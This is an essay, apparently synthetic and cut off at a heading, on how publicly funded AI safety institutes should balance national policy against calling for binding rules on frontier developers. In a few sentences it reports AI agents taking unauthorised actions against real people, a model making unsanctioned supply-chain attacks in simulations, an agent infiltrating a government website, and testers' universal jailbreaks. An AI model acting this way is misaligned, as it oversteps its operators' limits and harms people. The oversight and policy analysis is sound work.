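# How publicly funded AI safety bodies should position themselves between national policy and stronger constraints on developers

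## What publicly funded AI safety bodies are and what is asked of them

A publicly funded AI safety body is an organisation that a government pays to test, study or advise on the risks of advanced AI. Most date from 2023 or later, and most have no legal power over the companies whose products they examine. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK institute), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. Its American counterpart (the US centre) is a testing unit inside NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. The centre's third and current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The wording "Super Intelligence" follows an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, tells federal agencies to replace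 "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Both bodies work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, here called developers, build these models, and in 2023 they also did most of the safety testing. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives two reasons for the state to run its own tests. Outsiders could not verify what developers reported about their own models, and tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

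### How the bodies came about

The UK institute began as a task force that the British government set up in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The government made it a permanent institute around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, and the United States announced an institute the same month. Japan, Singapore and Canada followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of such bodies, though France, Italy, Germany and Australia had not yet announced one, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 overview on the OECD's AI policy website.

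South Korea, France, India and Australia have since set up their own institutes. The Australian institute was operating by May 2026, when it agreed to share research findings with the UK institute (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Ten countries have followed Britain, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

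*The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the European think tank CFG, describes how some governments created new AI safety bodies and others gave the job to existing organisations. Singapore used a research centre that it had funded since 2022. The EU gave the work to its AI Office, whose main task is to enforce the AI Act.

### What they do

The British government gave its institute three functions in 2023: testing advanced AI systems, researching how to make them safe, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. *AI Safety Institutes* lists the same three as the core functions of all such bodies. They also work on guidance and technical standards, which make up a large share of the work in the United States, where the centre is part of a standards agency.

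A test, or evaluation, usually measures whether a model can do something harmful, or whether its safeguards fail when somebody tries to get round them. In a typical example from October 2026, Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, worked with the US centre on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The test was meant to measure "uplift", the help that a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that roughly 30 frontier models were right about half the time, and the best about two thirds of the time. Most of them answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private, because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill.

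Testing of this kind is itself risky. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine hacking test, AI agents (models that act by themselves over many steps) had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Research on safeguards examines whether a protection works and how long it lasts. The institute's study of biology models that anyone can download, also from October 2026, tested leaving dangerous material out of a model's initial training data. The researchers found that this method is effective but may not last if someone trains the model further. A minister deciding whether to rely on it needs to know both findings.

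These bodies use this work to advise government. In its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, which accompanied the institute's survey of two years of tests, the UK government promised to use the findings in policy decisions and in dealings with developers. The bodies also advise companies directly. In October 2026, the US centre and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks the limits its operators set. ExecutiveGov reported that the steps include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before the agent resumes work, and notifying the government.

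These bodies have very different resources for this work. The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026).

### What most of them cannot do

Developers are free to ignore nearly all of what these bodies do. Most of the bodies cannot force a company to hand over a model, and they cannot block a release or issue fines. The British institute's founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not declare any system safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

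The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that testers will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when the public body and the company disagree about the danger. Disagreement is the hardest case, because a company can let the testers in, hear their warning and release the model anyway without breaking any of its promises.

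### Why testing before release needs the developer's consent

Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. At that stage the developer can still add safeguards or delay the release. Fixing problems after release is harder, and it may be impossible if the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are free to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

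Testing a model before release also makes the tester dependent on the developer. The Associated Press drew a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Such an agency can buy a car as any customer does, but an unreleased model exists only on computers that the developer controls. Testers can't buy a copy, and accessing the model without permission would be a break-in. The developer therefore has to open an account for them, send them a copy or invite them in. Where no law requires this, it may refuse or attach conditions, an arrangement usually called voluntary access.

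Developers can also grant testers different levels of access. "Black-box" access lets testers put questions to a model and read its answers, while "white-box" access lets them study its internal workings. Timing matters too, because a model that the developer has already fine-tuned may refuse requests that would reveal an ability it has. *AI Safety Institutes* treats these distinctions as crucial. A test with inadequate access can miss a danger even when everyone involved is honest.

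Safety bodies depend much less on developers for access once a model is public. The US centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The assessment was completed after Z.ai had released the weights in June 2026, so anyone could have downloaded the model.

Events in autumn 2026 showed that a developer's goodwill may not be enough to secure access for testers. According to press reports in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The UK institute wrote in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain had no legal claim to access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,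 confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### Ministry unit, arm's-length body, statutory footing, regulator

A body's legal powers determine whether it can force a developer to act, but its freedom to contradict its own government depends more on who can move, fund or close it.

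A ministry unit, such as the UK institute, is part of a government department. Its staff answer to a minister through the ordinary chain of command, and its money comes from the department's budget. In July 2026 the prime minister, in a single announcement, broke up the science ministry the institute belonged to and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector moved with it, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out.

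An arm's-length body is a public body that ministers fund but do not run. They set its purpose, and its head manages it from day to day. The same announcement included an ordinary example, a new agency to manage services such as civil service recruitment, pensions and security vetting. Such a body's independence may rest mostly on custom, in which case a minister who dislikes the results can reduce it.

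The legislature creates a statutory body by passing an act that sets its duties. Ministers may still restrict its budget or appoint a compliant head, but they cannot abolish it or change its task without another act.

A regulator has legal power to set or enforce requirements on companies. The EU AI Office, for example, can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the AI Act. The Commons committee wants a British regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The institute would continue to supply technical evidence.

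A regulator can be close to ministers. The AI Office, for example, has the strongest powers of any body in the table below, and it sits inside the European Commission department that handles digital policy. The table's information on the bodies in Japan, Singapore and France comes from CFG and dates from 2024.

| Body | Parent | Began | Legal powers over developers | Is promoting AI part of the official task? |
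|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | 2023 | None | Not in the current mission; the 2023 founding paper expected its work to increase adoption |
| US centre | NIST, in the Commerce Department | 2023 | None; voluntary agreements | Yes: opposing "burdensome" foreign rules and securing US dominance of standards |
| EU AI Office | European Commission (DG Connect) | 2024 | Can request information and impose sanctions | Yes, alongside enforcement |
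| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 | None | Not among the tasks that CFG lists |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | 2022 | None | Yes: it has to balance safety with innovation and adoption |
| France's AI Evaluation Center | Two public research and testing bodies, Inria and LNE | 2024 | None | In part: its tasks include innovation |

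### Two pulls

Governments want two things from these bodies, and the two do not always fit together.

Governments ask these bodies, among other things, to help with national policy, which can mean defending the government's approach to AI, encouraging people and firms to use it, or opposing other countries' rules. The US centre has the plainest instructions. Its tasks, listed on NIST's page, include representing American interests abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and testing American models for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. US policy at home is entirely voluntary. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), and a voluntary safety pact followed in September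 (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). If the centre's testers concluded that voluntary testing was failing, their evidence would count against the approach their colleagues have orders to defend abroad.

This pull is milder in Britain. The founding paper said that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption", and the Commons committee likewise argues that people will not adopt a technology they distrust. On this view, promoting AI and protecting the public are the same task. That view is much harder to hold when a test result gives a reason for delay than when tests find no problems.

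These bodies are also pulled towards constraining developers, either by using test findings to press them to do more or by telling the government that voluntary commitments are not enough. In October 2026 the UK institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks frontier companies "most urgently" need and proposes developing them with industry and others. Two weeks earlier it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) more often than previous OpenAI models. Findings like this are relevant both to what companies should do and to whether they should continue to decide that themselves.

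British policy on that last point was unsettled at the time. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, replied that the plans included no new regulatory powers, timetable or obligations on developers. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* covered the exchange. In November, the Commons committee called for a bill. If the director of the government's institute had written even a sentence in favour of binding rules during those weeks, ministers and developers would have taken it as choosing a side.

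### The decisions

Anyone who designs, runs or judges such a body must first decide how forcefully it should act. From least to most forceful, it can test in private, publish its findings, recommend practices, recommend rules, or campaign. The next question is whether one body can handle a dual mandate, meaning an official duty both to promote an industry and to protect people from it. The answer affects the body's legal form, reporting line and funding source.

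The rest falls mostly to the director once the body is running. The body has to advise, and sometimes warn, the government that funds it. It has to press developers who can withdraw their models from testing. It also has to decide how far to speak for national policy abroad, and on what terms to work with campaigners, independent researchers and the public at home.

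## Deciding how far the body should go in calling for rules

An AI safety body can respond to the same test result with a confidential letter, a public report, a list of recommended safeguards, a proposal for a law or a campaign speech. The director should choose among these before the first alarming result arrives. Developers and ministers will want to know in advance what the body does with bad news, and a choice made during a dispute looks like taking a side.

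### One finding at five positions

In a hypothetical study, a body recruits 200 people without laboratory training and asks them to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Half can use an unreleased model, Model X, and the other half have only a search engine. With the model, 30 of 100 people succeed, compared with 12 of 100 without it, an uplift of 18 percentage points. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about 7 to 29 points.

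| Position | What the body would write or say about Model X |
|---|---|
| Testing in private | To the developer: "30 of 100 novices completed the procedure with your model, against 12 of 100 without it. We attach the transcripts." |
| Publishing findings | "Model X raised novices' success from 12 in 100 to 30 in 100. The true increase probably lies between 7 and 29 points." |
| Recommending practices | "Before releasing a model that gives this much help, developers should screen laboratory requests and let an outside team try to defeat the screen." |
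| Recommending rules | "The law should oblige developers to show that such a screen works before release, and an authority should be able to delay a release until they do." |
| Campaigning | "Model X must stay off the market. Ask your representative to vote for the frontier AI bill on Thursday." |

One such result came from the UK institute's trends survey, released in December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed among the findings that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

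Private testing needs secure premises, good staff and a developer willing to give the body access to its models. The body's engineers can go through the transcripts with the developer's engineers and try to persuade them to fix any flaw. If the developer fixes it, the public is safer and nobody outside learns about it. If the developer does nothing, the body can only tell its minister.

To publish test results, a body needs a right to do so that no developer can veto, a procedure for removing details that would help an attacker, and someone to check the statistics before a company's lawyers examine them. It can disclose more over time. The UK institute's first technical post, in May 2024, gave results for leading models without naming them. By 2026 the institute, renamed the AI Security Institute, was naming models. It reported, for instance, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to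 complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish.

A body that recommends practices has to know what works as well as what fails. The Model X trial shows a danger, but it doesn't show that screening laboratory requests would bring the 30 successes back down to 12. To find out, the body needs another trial with the screen switched on. It also needs to know how many requests from honest chemists the screen would refuse.

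Work on practices can also make laws easier to draft later without proposing any. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the definitions that the US centre and its partner agencies issued with their ten practices for agent incidents. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The AI system is therefore the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The agencies also defined a near miss. Anyone drafting a legal duty to report such incidents would need definitions of this kind.

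Recommending rules takes skills that testers seldom have. Somebody must work out who would enforce the rule, what it would cost a small company, whether it would apply to models built abroad, and how developers would get round it. It also matters whether anyone asked for the body's opinion. A director who answers a parliamentary committee's question about a bill assumes less authority than one who volunteers the same opinion in a newspaper.

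A unit inside a ministry can hardly campaign. Britain's Civil Service Code requires officials to be impartial and to carry out ministers' decisions, and American law bars agencies from spending public money to urge citizens to lobby Congress. For most bodies, the realistic options are publishing, recommending practices and recommending rules.

A body can go further in calling for rules on some subjects than on others, and it may press harder in private than in public. An institute that publishes only technical advice may tell ministers in confidence that a law is needed, but outsiders can judge only what it says publicly.

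### The British statement of October 2026

The UK institute gave its clearest account of its position on 12 October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The institute wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear during development, before there is a product to release. It listed urgent controls but wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort.

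This is the third of the five positions, recommending practices, though it could lead to the fourth. The institute expects that the resulting best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". Technical standards are voluntary, but they can become binding when a law or contract refers to them. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a company that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the act. An institute that recommends practices may therefore shape rules without having called for them.

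The minister made the case for legislation, and the institute supplied technical content. On the same day, Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He also announced amendments to a cyber security bill to deal with loss of control over AI, including a duty to report serious incidents and near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* noted that much would depend on which organisations the reporting duty covered.

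That division of labour works well as long as the minister and the institute want roughly the same thing. It is less clear what the institute would do if developers ignored controls it had called urgent, and the record on this is a little awkward. In October 2023 the government published recommended processes because, according to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, best practice for frontier AI did not yet exist. Three years later the institute was again proposing to establish best practice with industry.

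Voluntary advice has not obviously failed. The time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold from one generation of models to the next, from minutes to several hours. But every system could still be bypassed in some way, and protection still varied between companies. After three years, a public body ought to be able to say which developers follow its advice, because otherwise neither the minister nor the institute can tell whether advice is enough.

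### The case for stopping short of rules, and the answers to it

The most principled argument for restraint is that people elect politicians to decide questions of value, including how much danger to tolerate in return for a useful technology. The physician Vinay Prasad makes a similar point about pandemic policy in *Nature-the science journal-endorsed Biden*, writing that science can describe the trade-offs but "cannot tell you what to value". Likewise, someone who has measured an uplift of 18 points has no special authority on whether Model X's value to medical research outweighs it.

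The argument is right about acceptable risk, but it leaves out the value choices that testers cannot avoid making. They choose what to test. A body that studies biological weapons and leaves fraud alone has already ranked two harms. They also choose how much of each kind of error to tolerate. The philosopher Heather Douglas developed this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), where "inductive risk" means the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Her best-known example concerns dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists read the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Calling a borderline slide a tumour risks needless regulation, calling it healthy risks poisoning people, and pathologists cannot tell from the slide which mistake is worse.

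Model X is a numerical example of the same problem. Suppose the developer's own safety policy promises stronger safeguards for any model whose uplift exceeds 20 points, and the measured uplift is 18, with an interval from 7 to 29. The body could respond to these data under either of two respectable policies. If it warns only when it is confident the model is over the line, it will say nothing. If it gives the all-clear only when it is confident the model is under the line, it will withhold the all-clear.

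Let *p* be the probability that the true uplift exceeds 20 points, *M* the harm of missing a real danger and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Warning is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. On these figures, and with no other information about the model, *p* is about 0.36, so the body should warn if it thinks a missed danger is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Comparing those harms is a value judgement, which laboratory tests can't settle, but most people would put the ratio far above 1.8 for a model whose weights are about to be published online permanently.

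Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may never replace evidence. For example, a tester who dislikes Model X's developer must not count a failed trial as a success.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, reached a related conclusion in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the expert committees that advised American regulators of chemicals, food and medicines. The committees and officials together decided which methods were sound and how much proof was enough, and they drew the line between "science" and "policy" as they went. Jasanoff did not regard this as corruption, and she thought advice worked better where scientists and officials had room to negotiate. Her findings still count against a director who insists that the body "only does the science", since that claim treats the body's own choices as beyond dispute.

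The practical remedy is to make these choices early and in the open. A minister or legislature can set the 20-point line before the test (the Commons committee has made a proposal on who should set acceptable risk), and the body can publish how it weighs the two kinds of error. The body may then say that a model is over the line and that present arrangements do not keep models under it. It would exceed its authority if it declared on its own that the line should be at 10.

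A more practical argument against advocacy is that it makes findings look biased. Outsiders cannot check the many small decisions in a test, so they look for clues about what the testers wanted. If the institute has called for a licensing law, they will suspect that its next alarming result was influenced by that position.

Critics have just as good a reason to doubt reassuring results from a body that never recommends a rule and belongs to a government with no wish to regulate. For example, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the December 2025 survey, it stated that the survey was "not intended to make policy recommendations". The announcement also mentioned that every system tested was open to some form of bypass, and said that "huge strides are being made". A reader could conclude from those results that voluntary cooperation is working, or that every tested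 product can be broken. The department chose what to stress, while the institute stayed neutral.

A safety body also has a reasonable fear of annoying the ministers who fund it and the developers who give it access, but recent British experience suggests that neutrality gives limited protection. The UK institute was not calling for binding rules in September 2026, when it lost access to new American models because of a White House request to developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. During that time, on 28 September, the institute published its unflattering result on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, and access still returned. This is a single episode in which Washington made the decisions, so it cannot show that criticism is safe, but it does show that a body can lose access for reasons unconnected with anything it has said.

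Not all developers dislike rules. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic was privately offering American lawmakers a draft bill in October. A call for rules might strain relations with one company and improve them with another. Nobody knows what the UK institute would lose by calling for rules, because it has not done so.

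Silence also has drawbacks. When the best-informed public body says nothing about rules, existing policy and the proposals of less cautious people prevail by default. According to a blog at Massey University, this happened in climate science, where interest groups moved into the space that cautious scientists had left, often without the evidence to support what they wanted. The details of such proposals matter. Anthropic's draft, for example, would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only where the risk came from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

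A legislator choosing between those bills would want to know how many recent models had come near such a threshold. Anthropic can answer for its own models. A public body that has tested several companies' models can answer for more of them, and it may be the only organisation that has seen the results side by side. If it doesn't share those results, the legislator has to choose without them.

### Pielke's four roles

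The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offers a way to help that legislator without lobbying. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he describes four roles for scientists. The pure scientist does research and leaves others to use it. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. The issue advocate argues for one course of action. The honest broker sets out the options and their likely consequences, and leaves the choice to those with the authority to make it.

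Pielke argues that an expert's role should depend on the situation. If a tornado is heading for a building, everybody inside wants to live, and a forecast of its path largely settles what to do, so the expert need only act as an arbiter. If people disagree about values, as they do over abortion, no amount of information produces agreement, and the expert has to choose between arguing for one option and laying out many. Pielke is most critical of what he calls stealth advocacy, in which scientists claim to report only the facts but select them to favour a policy.

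Private testing and publishing are mostly an arbiter's work, and recommending a rule is advocacy. Honest brokering doesn't correspond to any one of the five positions, because they differ in how hard the body presses, while brokering changes how many options are on the table. For Model X, a broker might say, "Voluntary screening would have stopped this help in the products of the companies that adopt it. A legal duty to screen would have covered the other companies' products too, at some cost to smaller firms. A ban on releasing weights would also have covered models that people run at home, but it would have ended much open research." A body can present all these options without favoring any of them.

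The scheme has serious weaknesses for a body inside a ministry. Choosing which options to list is a value choice of the kind Jasanoff described. Omitting a moratorium because the department finds the idea embarrassing is stealth advocacy. A list can also mislead by treating its options evenly when the evidence strongly favours one of them. And Pielke's test depends on whether people share goals and whether the facts are settled, which the parties to an AI dispute disagree about, since one side sees a case like his tornado and the other sees an argument about values.

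Pielke thought that brokering usually takes a committee with a mixture of expertise, which a team of machine-learning engineers lacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the UK institute to play an "honest broker role", but by this they mean that Britain is neither of the two AI superpowers and can be trusted by both.

Others prefer a sliding scale to fixed roles. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) describes one by the climate scientist Simon Donner, which places statements by how much normative judgement they contain, from reporting a result to urging a particular policy. The five positions work in much the same way. Donner's scale is a useful correction for a body that thinks of its technical advice as neutral, because it places even "developers should screen laboratory requests" some distance from pure science.

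### What experiments show about advocacy and credibility

Whether advocacy damages trust is partly a factual question, and researchers have tested it. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017 as *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* Each participant read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to a team member's article in The Conversation, *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The researchers randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to one of six posts, which ranged from a plain scientific finding to an endorsement of a specific policy.

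Wilson's credibility held up when he discussed policy options, urged people to act, or backed limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, and fell only when he called for new nuclear power stations (Pacific Standard, *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*). Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the posts. With about 200 readers per post, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), Donner welcomed the result but warned that scientists should not take it as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

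Beall and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Kotcher study, followed up the nuclear result. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson on one of four subjects. One version only described a danger, another also called for a law to warn the public about it, and the last also called for a law to impose a solution, which for flu meant compulsory annual vaccination. Participants rated Wilson on an eight-point scale. The table shows how his rating changed compared with the version that only described the danger, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

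| Subject | Call for a warning law | Call for a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* |
| Climate change | +0.29* | +0.01 |

Wilson's standing fell significantly over only one proposal, compulsory flu vaccination, which participants also found the most controversial. The drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not severe. Three of the eight proposals raised Wilson's standing. The researchers mistakenly labelled the rating scale's eight buttons from 1 to 7. This makes the ratings slightly less reliable, but it affected every group alike.

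Wilson asked for legislation in both the second and third versions, and asking for a law did not in itself hurt him. The harm depended on how contested the law was, and on three subjects even the more contested law did him no measurable harm.

Partisanship seems to be much more dangerous. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 4,260 responses, which randomly assigned participants to read about either the endorsement or something irrelevant. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. They also became less likely to read public health information from the journal, according to *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, a summary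 on its publisher's website. Their trust in American scientists overall fell too, but much less, as Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin note in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"* (2024).

The endorsement had almost no offsetting benefit. Zhang found small, mostly insignificant gains in trust among Biden supporters, and little evidence that it changed anyone's mind about either candidate.

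Surveys are a third kind of evidence. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found moderately high trust in scientists, averaging 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About half (52%) thought scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought they should not actively advocate particular policies. These opinions are about scientists in general, and people may feel differently about a scientist who has just advocated a policy they strongly oppose.

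### What carries over to a government body

The safest lesson to carry over is that what a body recommends matters more than whether it makes recommendations at all. A body that proposes something most people already accept, such as reporting serious incidents, probably risks little with the public. It risks more by proposing something that divides people along party lines, and siding with a party or candidate is a bad idea.

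Expectations also affect trust. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which a message gained trust when it matched what people expected climate scientists to do, whether inform or persuade, and lost trust when it didn't. The UK institute has said publicly that it does not seek to mandate requirements. If it decides that a rule is necessary, it would do well to announce its change of role before announcing the rule.

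Other parts of the evidence transfer badly to safety bodies. In the randomised experiments, members of the American public judged a fictional professor or a journal. A safety body's money and access depend on a few ministers and companies, and no experiment measured how those people react. Trust also varies with the type of scientist, which is the starting point of *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, so findings about climate researchers may not hold for people who test AI. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a study of seven European countries, recommends emphasising scientists' independence to raise trust, but a unit of the Cabinet Office has less independence to emphasise than a university.

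However, being official may sometimes help. According to Beall and colleagues, persuasion researchers have long found that people trust a speaker more when they believe the speaker is acting against his own interest. A government body acts against its own interest when it criticises government policy, so it may gain trust that it would not gain by praising the policy.

A testing body may need to worry more about its credibility with fellow scientists than with the public. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* (2025), a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing credibility with the public from the fear of losing it with fellow scientists, who alone can judge whether the work was objective. For a testing body, those scientists work at universities and at the developers. If they decide that the Model X trial was designed to frighten people,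 the body has lost its most useful readers, even if the public still trusts it.

### A rule for choosing

The simplest guard against overreach is to require new evidence for each step up the scale. To publish, the body must know that the model does something dangerous. To recommend a practice, it must know that the practice reduces the danger without too great a burden. To recommend a rule, it must also know that advice is not enough, either because some developers have ignored it or because no developer can follow it without losing ground to rivals that do not. A result on its own, however frightening, supports only publication and a request for delay.

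Urgency can justify acting faster and on less proof, but it does not make up for a missing kind of evidence. If Model X's developer plans to put the weights online on Friday, a missed danger would be permanent and the ratio of *M* to *F* is very high. A 36% chance that the model is over the line is then ample reason to telephone the developer and the minister the same day, but not to publish a draft licensing law that nobody has thought through.

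The body should also look for somebody else who can make the case for rules, as the government did in Australia. After an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, a review led by the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations, one of which was to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within set times. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate to make frontier developers allow independent evaluation of their models, manage serious risks and report incidents rapidly. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce these requirements and the country's safety institute would supply expertise. Under that arrangement the institute can advise on the rules without having to campaign for them.

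Independent experts can also call for rules. After the agent incidents of 2026, the NCSC, Britain's public cyber security authority, said that AI must be developed "with strong safeguards, real-time oversight", but did not say who would make companies comply. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC who can now speak for himself, wrote that nobody should test an agent without monitoring it and being able to stop it, and that this "should now be policy everywhere". He could write that because the companies had disclosed the incidents. When the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot make the argument, so the body has a duty to make it, at least to ministers and legislators with clearance to hear it. A fair test of whether the body can leave an argument to others is whether a well-informed outsider could make it from public documents alone.

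For Model X, the body might write to the developer and tell its minister at once, then publish the result when the model comes out or after a fixed number of weeks. Suppose it then reruns the trial with screening, and 14 novices succeed, down from 30. It would recommend screening specifically to every developer. Six months later it might check five companies and publish that two have not adopted it. It would then have the evidence for a rule. If a regulator or parliamentary committee had taken up the matter, the body would answer their questions. Otherwise, the body itself would recommend the rule in one sentence, with the three sets of results attached.

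The warning signs below are inferred from the cases above, because nobody has tested which signs predict trouble. A body is probably pressing too softly when its reports keep finding the same weakness and no developer has changed anything, or when companies quote its tests in their launch material and leave out the unfavourable results. The most worrying sign is a minister arguing that no law is needed because the experts have not asked for one, since the experts may have kept quiet as a matter of policy and not because they think a law is unnecessary.

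A body is probably pressing too hard for rules when outsiders can predict its conclusion before it has run the test. Another sign is a recommendation that rests on steps nobody has measured, as when one trial on one model is used to justify a licensing scheme. Journalists may start asking for the director's opinion instead of the data. Opposition politicians may quote the body as an ally, after which people will doubt its reassuring results as much as its alarming ones. The clearest sign is that the body has failed to publish a sound result that pointed the other way.

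## Deciding whether one body should both promote AI and restrain it

A body that must both promote AI and restrain it can misjudge the risks even after it has settled how hard to press for rules. Governments have given similar mandates to bodies overseeing nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and in each field politicians changed the mandate after an accident or a long loss of public trust. AI safety bodies are still too new to show how such a mandate works for them, so the evidence has to come from those older cases.

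### How two duties distort one judgement

A dual mandate can mislead an honest director. Suppose that Model X, the imaginary model from the novices' laboratory trial, is ready for release. Adding a screen for laboratory requests would take three months and cost the national industry £40 million in lost sales. Without the screen, there is a 2% chance of a misuse that does £5 billion of damage. That is an expected loss of £100 million, so the delay is worth its cost.

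A director responsible for growth as well as safety sees these sums differently. The £40 million in lost sales will show up within months, and the developer's chief executive will raise it with the minister. The misuse probably won't happen, and if it does, investigators may never trace it to Model X. If they would trace it in only one case out of four, the director can expect blame for only £25 million of the £100 million in expected harm, which is less than the lost sales. The director would then wrongly favour release, and would make the same error whenever the delay costs between £25 million and £100 million.

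A director whose only duty is safety tends to err the other way. Nobody blames a safety body for lost sales, so a delay costing £150 million may look as attractive to it as one costing £40 million. Separating the roles therefore replaces one bias with another, and someone else, usually a minister, has to weigh the safety advice against growth. The benefit is that the two offices have to disagree openly about decisions a single director could have made alone.

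Money and careers add to the bias. When promoting and restraining AI draw on one budget, engineers get thanks for helping companies through their paperwork but complaints for looking for faults. Staff who hope to move to the growth division will hesitate to annoy it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

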